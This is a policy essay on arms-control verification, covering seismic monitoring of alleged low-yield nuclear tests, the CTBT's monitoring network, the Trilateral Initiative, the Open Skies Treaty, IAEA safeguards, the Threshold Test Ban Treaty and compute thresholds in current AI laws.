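Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, gave more details on 17 February in a discussion published as Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw saw very little chance that it was anything but a single explosion, and said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast. But when a reporter asked about the yield, he said it was impossible to tell.

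By the formula for the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons for an explosion packed tightly in rock. This estimate is rough because seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions at a different site. According to Liang, a 2012 report by the US National Academies estimated that decoupling reduces the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, and gave the largest reduction on record, in salt, as a factor of 70. The same signal could therefore come from an unconcealed explosion of 5 tons, a decoupled one of 100 to 200 tons, or something other than a nuclear explosion.

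Other evidence has not settled the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, found a small signal at the same time from the region of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Liang reports that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves. This fits an explosion, which mostly pushes outward, but an earthquake can look the same in a single good recording. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports no signs of a test on that date, though a concealed test might leave none. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

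The American case may rest on intelligence as well as seismology. Christopher Ford, who held senior arms control posts at the State Department during Trump's first term, argues in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026) that officials could only have known about China's preparations from intelligence, which they would not publish. He finds the claims highly credible. He also recalls that the State Department complained in 2020 that China had frequently blocked data from its own IMS stations. But outsiders can't check secret intelligence, and Yeaw's public argument was about the seismic record, which doesn't support the confidence he expressed. Even if the event was an explosion, the seismic waves cannot show that it was nuclear.

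The CTBTO attributes part of the difficulty to the treaty not being in force, because the procedures for resolving disputed claims and smaller explosions will be available only once it is. An on-site inspection might find radioactive gas or a recently dug cavity, but it would not have been straightforward here. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, and the treaty allows an inspection area to be no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. Inspectors might therefore have had to choose which place to visit, although locations for such small events are imprecise and the true distance may be much smaller.

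The 500-ton figure also depends on more than the stations. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, notes that the detection threshold varies by region and is not low enough to catch weapon-sized explosions in cavities. He recommends waveform cross-correlation, in which a computer compares new recordings with those of past events from the same area. Waves from neighbouring sources travel through nearly the same rock and so have similar shapes, which lets the computer pick out a familiar pattern even when noise almost hides it. Liang cites a 2020 estimate by two researchers at a US weapons laboratory that this method could reveal explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. The United States also set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US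 says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

### Do tests this small matter?

Critics think the gap is a serious defect. Yeaw called it a flaw "baked into the treaty", because a state that learns a lot from undetectable tests can gain an advantage over one that obeys the rules. He quoted a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, who had warned the Senate in 1999 that this would put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Yeaw also argued that states do not take such risks unless they expect a significant gain. Ford believes even extremely small tests can teach weapons designers something useful, and he wants the United States to conduct some itself.

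Defenders reply that tests of this size cannot produce weapons that would change the strategic balance. Corden relies on the same 2012 report by the National Academies, which judged that Russia and China would be unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapons beyond their testing experience without several multi-kiloton tests, which the IMS should detect. The report found that hydronuclear tests could give Russia some benefit, but probably not new strategic capabilities. Corden also complains that as detection improved, critics began to worry about smaller and smaller explosions.

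The table combines the report's findings, as Liang and Corden give them, with what CTBTO says the IMS can do.

| Size of test | Possible military use | Can the IMS identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydronuclear | Safety tests, some improvements to design software, checks on some simple fission weapons | No |
| Larger, but under 100 tons | Safety tests, development of low-yield fission weapons | Not reliably |
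| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improved implosion designs, proof tests of compact weapons | From about 500 tons, if unconcealed |
| Several kilotons | Confidence in new types of strategic weapons | Yes |

The third row is the hardest for defenders because a proof test of a compact weapon has practical value, and a state could hide a test of a few hundred tons in a cavity. Yeaw's concern about smaller, shorter-range nuclear weapons is therefore better founded than a fear that secret tests will produce a new generation of strategic warheads.

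However, a state that tries to hide such a test still risks being caught, because the chance of detection falls gradually as the yield gets smaller. Corden explains that the National Academies calculated the yields at which networks would have a 90% or a 10% chance of detecting a test. To keep the risk of detection by the IMS and other open networks to 10% or less, a state would have to stay below one kiloton even if it used a cavity. Other countries' satellites and spies add to that risk. The state also can't be sure how well the cavity will work until after the explosion.

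A treaty matched to its network might not have served the critics better. Under a one-kiloton threshold, China could have openly carried out the tests that the United States now accuses it of preparing in secret. The United States could have openly tested at that level too, which is roughly the equality that Ford wants. But China has carried out 45 known nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so China would probably have had more to learn.

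## Has the test-ban network gone out of date while the treaty waits?

According to *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015), the plan was to spend three years preparing the CTBT's verification system. The treaty has still not entered into force after thirty years, longer than most electronic equipment lasts. In 1996 the negotiators wrote some details of the network into the treaty and left others to technical manuals, and this division has largely determined which parts could keep up with changing technology.

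### What the treaty fixes

Article IV names the four monitoring technologies. A protocol gives the number of stations for each, and an annex to the protocol lists each station. In the edition published by CTBTO (2023), each seismic entry gives the responsible state, the place, the coordinates to a tenth of a degree (about 11 kilometres from north to south) and the station type. Each station is either an array or a single "three-component" station, which records ground motion in three directions. The protocol and its annexes are legally part of the treaty.

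The treaty leaves sensor specifications, data formats and security procedures to operational manuals, which under Article II are not part of the treaty.

The negotiators listed many sites before anyone had surveyed them. An early CTBTO planning document scheduled surveys of 55 stations for 1997, the year after the treaty opened for signature. Some entries in the annex allow for this uncertainty. Several primary stations, including Hailar and Lanzhou in China, may start with three-component instruments and become arrays later. A note allows the Turkish array at Belbashi to move to Keskin. Three entries in the seismic and radionuclide tables name no country, and they come where India would appear alphabetically. Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1 to the Protocol*, a commentary on the list, explains that the Preparatory Commission will choose sites for the stations originally intended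 for India, without using the treaty's procedure for changes. The Commission, made up of all the states that have signed the treaty, is responsible for building the network.

### How the parties could change it

The parties undertake in Article IV, paragraph 11, to examine satellites and other additional technologies, but adding one to the IMS requires a formal amendment under Article VII. A party sends its proposal to the organisation's Director-General, who circulates it. If a majority of the parties declare within 30 days that they support considering it, the Director-General calls an Amendment Conference. More than half of all the parties must vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. It takes effect 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

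The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, points out that this lets each party veto an amendment either by voting no or by voting yes and never ratifying it. If the nine missing states joined the 179 that have ratified, the treaty would have at least 188 parties, and any one of them could keep a new technology out of the network.

Changing a station is easier because the treaty treats the number, location and type of stations as administrative or technical matters, which have a simplified procedure. The states directly affected must agree to the change. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council, made up of 51 parties, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the Council supports the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it passes. If a party objects, the Conference, which includes all the parties, decides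 at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. Approved changes normally take effect 180 days later, but under the treaty the Council is to recommend, as a rule, that station changes take effect immediately. Moving a station could therefore take about six months if nobody objected.

### What can change before the treaty is in force

Neither procedure is available yet. Parties can propose changes only "after the entry into force of this Treaty", and until then there is no Conference or Executive Council. Even the official procedure for changing a manual needs the Council's approval.

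The Preparatory Commission fills part of this gap. Under the resolution that created it in November 1996, it must draft the manuals, run the stations provisionally and recommend to the first Conference any changes to the station list. It decides matters of substance by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. It can revise a draft manual whenever its members agree, because the draft has no legal force until the Conference adopts it.

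A station that has to move therefore goes on a list of recommended changes, and the annex stays as it is until the Conference acts. The Commission's members received a three-page paper, CTBTO's *Annex 7, Consideration of refinements to station coordinates and names/codes* (1998), less than two years after the treaty opened for signature. CTBTO's *Refinements to IMS stations coordinates and codes* (1999) contained a seven-page table of stations whose entries in the annex needed adjusting, and another set of adjustments followed in CTBTO's *Refinements to IMS station coordinates and codes* (2000). Some of these adjustments may have been small, since a move of a few kilometres is enough to make the printed coordinates wrong.

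| Part of the network | Where the rule is | After entry into force | Before entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring technologies | Article IV | Formal amendment, which any party can veto | No procedure |
| Number, location and type of stations | Protocol and its Annex 1 | Simplified procedure | The Commission recommends changes to the first Conference |
| Sensor specifications and data formats | Operational manuals | Executive Council approves changes | The Commission revises its drafts |

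Giovannini (2021) warned in *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* that the network could lose its technological edge because nobody can change its design before the treaty enters into force. That claim is too broad. Nobody can add a fifth monitoring technology or change the official list of stations before then, but the Commission can replace a sensor, a data link or a computer program with a better one of the same kind, and it has done so.

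### What engineers have replaced

Xenon detection has improved greatly since 1996. Radioactive xenon is valuable evidence because it doesn't react chemically, so it can escape from an underground explosion when most other debris stays trapped. In the mid-1990s, nobody had an automatic xenon detector ready for use at a remote station.

The negotiators wrote a loose requirement for radionuclide stations into the protocol, which doesn't specify a type of detector or a sensitivity. All 80 stations must be able to detect radioactive particles, but only 40 must also be able to detect noble gases such as xenon when the treaty enters into force. The Preparatory Commission recommends which 40, and the Conference decides later how to equip the rest.

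This left engineers free to compare designs. The International Noble Gas Experiment, which began in 1999, ran prototypes from France, Russia, Sweden and the United States side by side in Freiburg, Germany. The Commission specified detectors that could find xenon-133 at one millibecquerel per cubic metre, or one decay every 1,000 seconds in a cubic metre of air. Later versions of the French and Swedish systems can detect concentrations several times lower. After North Korea's test in February 2013, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon that probably came from the explosion. The flexible requirement helped with the design but did not get all 40 stations equipped quickly. Oleson reports that only 22 had noble gas equipment in 2015.

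The data centre has even more freedom to change its software. The protocol provides for the centre's procedures to develop over time and leaves open the list of signal features it may use to screen out natural events. The centre has been replacing the prototype's software in stages. Randy Bell, who directed the centre in 2015, told Oleson that it could also use outside researchers' algorithms to find smaller events in its recordings.

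The centre also handles much more data than it used to. In 2015 it received 10 to 15 gigabytes a day from more than 280 stations. By September 2025 it was receiving 36 gigabytes a day from 307 of the planned 321, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025). If the two figures count the same things, the average station was sending two to three times as much data as in 2015.

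Xyoli Pérez Campos, who directs the CTBTO's IMS division, said at the organisation's 2025 science conference that the area within which the IMS could place a North Korean test had shrunk from 800 square kilometres to about 100. Better equipment can explain only part of this improvement, because more stations were working by the later tests and North Korea's explosions had become larger.

Equipment in the ocean is harder to replace. The station at the Juan Fernández Islands off Chile is one of only six in the network that use hydrophones (underwater microphones) connected to the shore by cable. Engineers laid a cable there in 2003. A tsunami destroyed the station in February 2010, and in 2014 engineers were still repairing it and had not yet put the new hydrophones into the sea. They could rebuild at the same place without changing the annex.

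The repair took longer than the treaty's rules allow for. Once the treaty is in force, the Director-General will be able to arrange temporary cover for a broken station for up to one year, renewable for one more. The temporary equipment must not raise the number of working stations above the number in the treaty.

### What has stayed the same

The network still has the four technologies and the planned number of stations that the negotiators agreed on. It still divides its seismic stations into primary ones, which send data continuously, and auxiliary ones, which send it on request. That division made sense when data links were slow and expensive. Today the entire network's 36 gigabytes a day averages about 3.3 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections can carry.

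The division between primary and auxiliary stations also determines who pays. Under Article IV, the organisation pays to operate and maintain the primary stations. For an auxiliary station, it pays mainly to transmit and authenticate the data and to bring the station up to standard, while the host country covers most of the running costs. Turning an auxiliary station into a primary one would transfer costs to the other members, so they have a financial reason to leave the categories alone even if seismologists would prefer to change them. This could become a case of lock-in, but proving it would require evidence that members had rejected a useful change because of the cost rules.

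Satellites are the best-known omission from the network. Giovannini points out that commercial satellites are now cheap and common, which weakens the old objection about cost. But most of them take images, which might show new tunnels or disturbed ground at a test site but can't replace the flash detectors that China proposed.

The network also makes little formal use of seismometers outside it. Japan has more than 4,000 that contribute to its earthquake warning system, compared with the 170 seismic stations planned for the IMS worldwide. Terry Wallace, a seismologist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Oleson that national networks provide more detailed local and regional monitoring because IMS stations are spread thinly to cover the whole world.

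The treaty does let a country add an outside station by paying to have it certified as a "cooperating national facility". The data centre would then call on the station's data at a party's request, to help clarify a suspicious event or consider an on-site inspection. But the Executive Council must agree to this arrangement, so it will not be available until the treaty enters into force. Meanwhile, governments and researchers can consult outside stations themselves.

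### Proposals to redesign the network

The CTBTO's 2025 conference included a panel on whether to redesign the network. The panel's abstract, *Treaty Verification Regime across the Generations* (2025), suggested that there "might be room for further improvement or optimization" in a network designed in the 1990s, given newer technologies and years of operating experience. The speakers included Richards and Console, who have both written about the history of test-ban monitoring. According to the Seismological Society of America's account of the conference, talks on the network's future focused mostly on keeping the existing stations working, although some researchers presented seismic data from seafloor cables.

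Giovannini makes a more radical proposal, which is to separate the IMS from the treaty until the treaty enters into force and make it an independent observatory for nuclear testing. The observatory could adopt new technologies more easily and involve universities, companies and non-governmental organisations. She admits that this might weaken the network's political standing among the countries that invested in the treaty, and that rich countries might come to dominate it. A new organisation would presumably also have to renegotiate the agreements that the Preparatory Commission has with the countries hosting the stations. Aust and colleagues found that legal and financial problems often complicated those agreements the first time.

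The case for separation depends on how much the delay is setting the network back. There is some evidence of technical lock-in for satellite monitoring, which would be a fifth technology. The negotiators knew about satellites, but they listed the network's technologies in the treaty rather than in a manual, so the Commission cannot add satellites now. However, states can already use their own satellites or buy images, and they might not agree to pay for a shared system even if the treaty allowed one. Within its four existing technologies, the network has improved during the delay. As early as 2008, Aust and colleagues noted reports that it was performing significantly better than the negotiators had expected.

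### The cost of renewal

Pérez Campos told the 2025 conference that the technologies at each station age or become obsolete at different rates. The CTBTO used to mainly react to problems, but it now has a rolling 20-year plan that spreads out replacements and their costs. New instruments need calibration before installation and regularly afterwards, because transport, temperature and depth can affect their readings. Sergio Barrientos, who directs Chile's National Seismological Center, was more worried about losing experienced staff, whose knowledge of the stations is hard to replace.

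According to CTBTO sources cited by Giovannini, building and running the IMS had cost nearly $1 billion by 2021, compared with early estimates of roughly $80 million. The comparison may exaggerate the overrun, because the larger figure includes about 25 years of operation and an estimate made for a three-year preparation would not. Over 25 years, $1 billion averages about $40 million a year. The CTBTO's 2015 budget, which also paid for the data centre and the rest of the organisation, was about $126 million.

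Giovannini thinks maintenance is the weak point, because governments underestimated its cost or left it out of their budgets. Repairs don't attract the political attention and press coverage that new stations did. It is also hard to persuade taxpayers to keep funding a treaty with no prospect of entering into force soon.

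## What do other arms control agreements show about building the equipment first?

The CTBT's negotiators had a working seismic network to copy, and they wrote much of it into the treaty. Other agreements settled the technical details at different stages, and one project settled them for an agreement that was never reached.

| Case | What was settled early | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative | A pass-or-fail test for weapon plutonium, 1996–2002 | No agreement to use it |
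| Treaty on Open Skies | Types of sensor and a 30 cm limit on detail, 1992 | Digital cameras and sharper commercial satellites |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards | The amounts of nuclear material whose loss inspectors should notice, 1970s | Pressure to lower them |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | A legal limit of 150 kilotons, 1974 | An agreed way to measure yield, 1990 |

### A plutonium test without an agreement

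After the Cold War, Russia and the United States dismantled thousands of warheads and declared tens of tons of plutonium surplus. The Trilateral Initiative was an attempt to put such material under permanent monitoring by the IAEA. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023) dates the initiative to a meeting on 17 September 1996. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, but weapon plutonium was a special problem because its shape and exact composition were secret.

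The participants first had to decide what the inspectors would try to confirm. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the options ranged in ambition from accepting only material with no secret properties to following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The participants chose to accept secret items without trying to prove that they came from warheads. Although this made the task manageable, it meant that the equipment could confirm the presence of weapon-grade plutonium but not that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

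The *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* explains how the test worked. A gamma-ray detector measured the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, which had to be 0.1 or less for the material to count as weapon-grade. A second detector measured the mass of plutonium-240 by counting neutrons, almost all of which come from that isotope splitting spontaneously. Dividing that mass by the ratio gives the mass of plutonium-239. For example, 120 grams of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.06 implies 2 kilograms of plutonium-239. These figures were secret, so a computer compared them with agreed thresholds behind an "information barrier", and the inspectors saw only a green or a red light.

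The three parties held about 98 meetings in six years. They had nearly finished a model legal agreement by November 2001 and had outlined inspections at one storage site in each country. But new presidents had taken office in both countries, and the Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that included the initiative. Shea later wrote that the new administrations had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". The parties declared the work complete in September 2002.

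The design had already survived one important change. The Americans planned to submit pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, but Russia decided to melt its pits into 2-kilogram balls first. The test worked on plutonium in any shape, so it still worked on the balls, whereas an instrument built to recognise particular warheads would have been useless. But the Americans thought inspecting balls was much less significant than inspecting pits, and lost some of their enthusiasm.

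American and Russian laboratories carried on without the IAEA. VNIIEF, a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, built an instrument called the AVNG with American funding, according to Smith and MacArthur's annotated bibliography, *AVNG* (2019). The laboratories demonstrated it to a joint audience in June 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium (*AVNG system demonstration*). It checked for more than 2 kilograms of plutonium and for an isotope ratio below 0.1 (*Testing the AVNG*).

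Nobody had fully solved the problem of trust in the equipment. Inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a pass, while the host worries that it will leak secrets. According to Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the host would have examined it by undisclosed methods and might have rejected it without giving a reason or returning it. The parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the IAEA would still have to authenticate the AVNG before using it. The parties had also done no similar work on highly enriched uranium, which emits too few neutrons for the same method.

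Little of this work went into an actual agreement. The 0.1 ratio also appears in a 2000 agreement in which the United States and Russia each committed to dispose of 34 tons of plutonium. But a different American team negotiated that agreement, so the match doesn't show that the ratio came from the initiative. Russia has since formally withdrawn from the agreement (Slivyak, 2025, *How Russia Tried to Con the U.S. Out of Money*). Speakers at a seminar described in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) thought the methods could still help verify a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, if states ever negotiate one.

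Nobody was held to the AVNG when they wanted something better, so this was not technical lock-in. The loss was mainly time and money spent on equipment that had no legal use. Mayhew concludes that technical work should continue even when politics is unfavourable, so that a method is ready when governments want it. An earlier finish might have helped, since the governments that started the initiative were keener on it than their successors. But neither country negotiated an agreement, though Shea thought either could have done so within months of the end.

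Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, draws a more cautious lesson from working on the instrument at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He argues that potential treaty partners cannot design a general measurement system together because the problem is too large. They need to know which items they will measure and which facts about those items are secret. The AVNG was feasible because the participants had agreed in advance on three properties of one material. Luke proposes that each country study the general problem alone, then work with the others once they have defined an agreement.

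His argument limits how far the test-ban experience can serve as a model. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) explores a disarmament version of the group that designed the CTBT's seismic network, but says the new group's research should not assume which disarmament steps states will take. Seismologists could work without knowing the treaty's terms because they knew they would be measuring ground motion, but people designing a warhead detector have no similar certainty about what they will need to measure.

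### Digital cameras under the Open Skies Treaty

The Treaty on Open Skies allows its members to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph military sites. States signed it in March 1992, and it entered into force in January 2002. It lists the permitted sensors (ordinary cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar) and limits ordinary cameras to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, so objects closer together than about 30 centimetres should blur into one.

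The resolution limit caps the detail an image can show, so an aircraft with a sharper camera has to fly higher. In principle the limit suits film and digital cameras equally well. But the original procedures were for film, and all the members have to certify a new sensor or aircraft before anyone can use it on treaty flights.

In 2015 the Open Skies Treaty's consultative commission adopted five decisions on the change to digital cameras, after the United States had worked for a year to arrange it. A US spokesperson quoted in UNIAN's *TASS* called film cameras "increasingly obsolete". Russia had a digital camera ready before the United States did. The Aviationist's *Analysing U.S. Departure From The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) says Russia had a suitable one for its An-30B aircraft in 2013, and attributes the American delay to disputes in Congress over money and priorities.

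Early in 2016, Russia asked the other members of the Open Skies Treaty to certify a digital camera on the long-range Tu-154 aircraft. The treaty allows 120 days for certification, according to SC Magazine. In March, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Vincent Stewart, told Congress that digital techniques would give Russia a significant advantage in studying American bases, ports and infrastructure. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* calls this surprising, since members had been discussing the change for a decade and American officials were heavily involved in certification. In June, experts from 22 countries confirmed that the camera met the treaty's requirements (Sputnik's *Russia First to Adopt Digital Cameras on Open Skies Flights* (2016)).

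Another dispute followed in September 2018 over a newer Russian aircraft, the Tu-214. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* reports that the United States was the only one of 23 participating countries to refuse certification, although members had approved its camera for other aircraft two years earlier. The United States gave no explanation and soon reversed its decision. An analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *US Denies Russian Plane Permission* saw no technical reason for the refusal.

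Congress was using the equipment to put pressure on Russia at the time. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*, a defence act passed in August 2018 put conditions on money for America's digital cameras. The act also withheld money for decisions to certify infrared and radar sensors unless Russia complied with the Open Skies Treaty. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights over Kaliningrad. In January 2020 the US Air Force was still seeking two new aircraft and a digital system, costing about $250 million (Heritage Foundation, 2020). The United States left the treaty that November, and Russia left a year later.

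Commercial satellites had meanwhile caught up with the aircraft. In 1992 nobody could buy satellite images with close to 30-centimetre detail, but in 2014 an American company launched a satellite that could provide it. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, agrees that satellites can often match or beat the treaty's images. It adds that fixed orbits and clouds limit what satellites can photograph, and that most treaty members have little or no access to them. Open Skies flights also give both sides copies of the same pictures, which makes it harder for either to dismiss them as fakes. Better satellites therefore made the flights less valuable, especially to the United States, but did not replace them.

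The slow move to digital cameras meets the first two conditions for lock-in, since members knew the cameras were better and the treaty allowed them. The delay largely fails the third condition, because American budget disputes and distrust of Russia explain most of it. The need for unanimous certification made the delay worse, because one country could hold up an aircraft for reasons unrelated to its camera. The 30-centimetre limit reflected how much members were willing to reveal, so sharper cameras alone were not a reason to change it.

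### Eight kilograms of plutonium

IAEA inspectors compare a country's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and they need to know how large a loss must be to matter. In the 1970s the IAEA adopted "significant quantities": 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Someone might be able to make a first nuclear explosive from roughly either amount. The IAEA uses these figures to set its detection goals and plan inspections.

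Critics have long thought the figures are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said publicly that 4 kilograms is enough for a weapon. In the 1990s, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting the plutonium figure to 1 kilogram.

The IAEA argues that a significant quantity should be larger than the amount in a finished bomb because it includes the material a country would lose while converting and shaping it. This reasonably answers the Nagasaki comparison, since losing a quarter of 8 kilograms would leave 6. The argument is much weaker against the 4-kilogram figure, because a country would have to lose half its plutonium, and it could recover some of the scrap.

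Lowering the significant quantity would be expensive. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, which is already ten significant quantities at the current 8 kilograms each. If the significant quantity were cut to 1 kilogram, the uncertainty would be eighty significant quantities, and the IAEA would need better measurements or much more surveillance to claim that it could detect the loss of one. Its member states would have to pay for the extra work, and the plants would face more disruption.

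The right figure also depends on what the inspectors are trying to prevent. Shea recalls that the Trilateral Initiative's experts treated the loss of about 1% of the monitored stock as strategically important, although they never formally adopted it as a standard. For a stock of 34 tons, 1% is 340 kilograms, more than forty times the IAEA's significant quantity. That threshold is sensible for a country that already has thousands of warheads but far too high for one that has none.

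Of the cases here, the IAEA's 8-kilogram figure for plutonium comes closest to technical lock-in. Critics have proposed lower figures, and the IAEA could adopt one without amending a treaty because safeguards agreements refer to "significant quantities" without giving numbers. But much of the cost of a lower figure comes from the difficulty of measuring plutonium, and the IAEA would have faced that cost even if it had chosen 4 kilograms at the start. The early choice added only the cost of changing inspection plans and plant procedures built around 8 kilograms. The third condition remains unproven without evidence that this added cost prevented a revision.

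### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, before their governments had agreed on how to estimate the yield of each other's tests. The treaty limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. A protocol required the two countries to exchange information about the geology of their test sites and the yields of some past explosions for calibration. However, they would exchange the data only after ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty for sixteen years. In 1976 both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

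American seismologists had good data relating magnitude to yield in Nevada, but the main Soviet test site was in eastern Kazakhstan. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is relatively hot and absorbs more seismic energy. The older, colder rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better, so an explosion of the same yield there produces a larger magnitude at distant stations.

The formula for the Kazakh site gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for a 150-kiloton explosion. If the roughly fourfold gap in yield between the two sites at magnitude 4.75 also held for larger explosions, a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would have had about the same magnitude as a 600-kiloton test in Nevada.

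American analysts corrected for this bias but disagreed about how large the correction should be. With the Kazakh formula, an error of 0.2 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.8, enough to make a 150-kiloton test look like one of nearly 280 kilotons.

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations of the limit. Many seismologists thought the administration's correction was too small and that the tests were consistent with the treaty. The administration refused to seek ratification without better verification, so the two sides still did not exchange the calibration data that would have helped settle the argument.

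The United States and the Soviet Union began to resolve the problem in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Engineers placed a cable in a hole near the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushed the cable from the end. By measuring how quickly the cable shortened, they could work out the shock wave's speed and calculate the yield without knowing how the mantle affected distant seismic signals.

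A new protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed such measurements for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and gave each side access to seismic stations in the other's territory. The treaty finally entered into force on 11 December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October. In Baker's assessment, there have been no clear violations of any of the test-ban treaties.

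Waiting for the treaty before agreeing on measurements therefore led to years of accusations that were probably wrong. But the delay had political causes too. The 1988 experiment shows that the two countries could calibrate their methods fairly quickly once they wanted to. They also could have exchanged geological data in the 1970s if they had not tied the exchange to ratification.

The negotiators avoided a worse problem by setting the limit in kilotons, which let scientists improve the conversion from magnitude to yield without changing the treaty. A limit set in seismic magnitude, as the United States proposed in 1960, would have made the geological bias part of the law.

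Waiting had a worse result with biological weapons. States agreed to ban them in 1972 without a verification system, and later tried and failed to negotiate one. *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), a report on a conference of diplomats and experts, attributes the failure partly to an overly broad mandate and partly to a lack of political priority. Many participants thought verification work should begin before a treaty, to show negotiators what is feasible. Others replied that technical work can go only so far without negotiations.

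## Will a compute threshold chosen now still measure the right thing when an AI treaty comes?

Proposals for AI treaties often set their limits in training FLOP, which is practical to measure but only loosely related to what the parties want to control. That makes it more like seismic magnitude than like the kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which applies to the explosion itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training FLOP and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a compute threshold would instead trigger audits, and a network of government safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

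Neither treaty exists, but several laws already contain compute thresholds, and negotiators would probably start from those. If a threshold is out of date, they could fix it by changing the number. But training FLOP could turn out to be the wrong thing to measure, in which case changing the number wouldn't help.

### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change the number |
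|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, model testing, incident reports | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | The Legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar reports, with incidents reported within 72 hours | The state legislature |

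In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The developer can try to rebut this, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient.

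The Commission makes such changes through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that doesn't need a new law. It must first consult experts from the member states, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, and Parliament or the Council can revoke its power at any time. The provision, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A new threshold could therefore take effect within six months of the Commission adopting it. The official text as of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, although legislators had just amended other parts of the Act.

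The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can act on its advice.

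New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has almost the same definition of a frontier model as California's law. The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state began registering large developers in November 2026 (AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026)). A new state office will recommend updates each year from 2028. It can also make rules to implement the law, but the amendment doesn't expressly let it change the 10²⁶ compute threshold.

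The United States still has no federal threshold. *United States* (Tam) describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress that had not become law by late November 2026. The newest, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 20 November 2026), was an updated FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI legislation.

The 10²⁶ threshold has already outlasted the rule that introduced it. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the number that September, in nearly the same words, and New York followed. California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. Shared definitions make compliance easier for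 companies that operate in several states, but they make it harder for one state to change its number alone, which is similar to why the railway gauge lasted.

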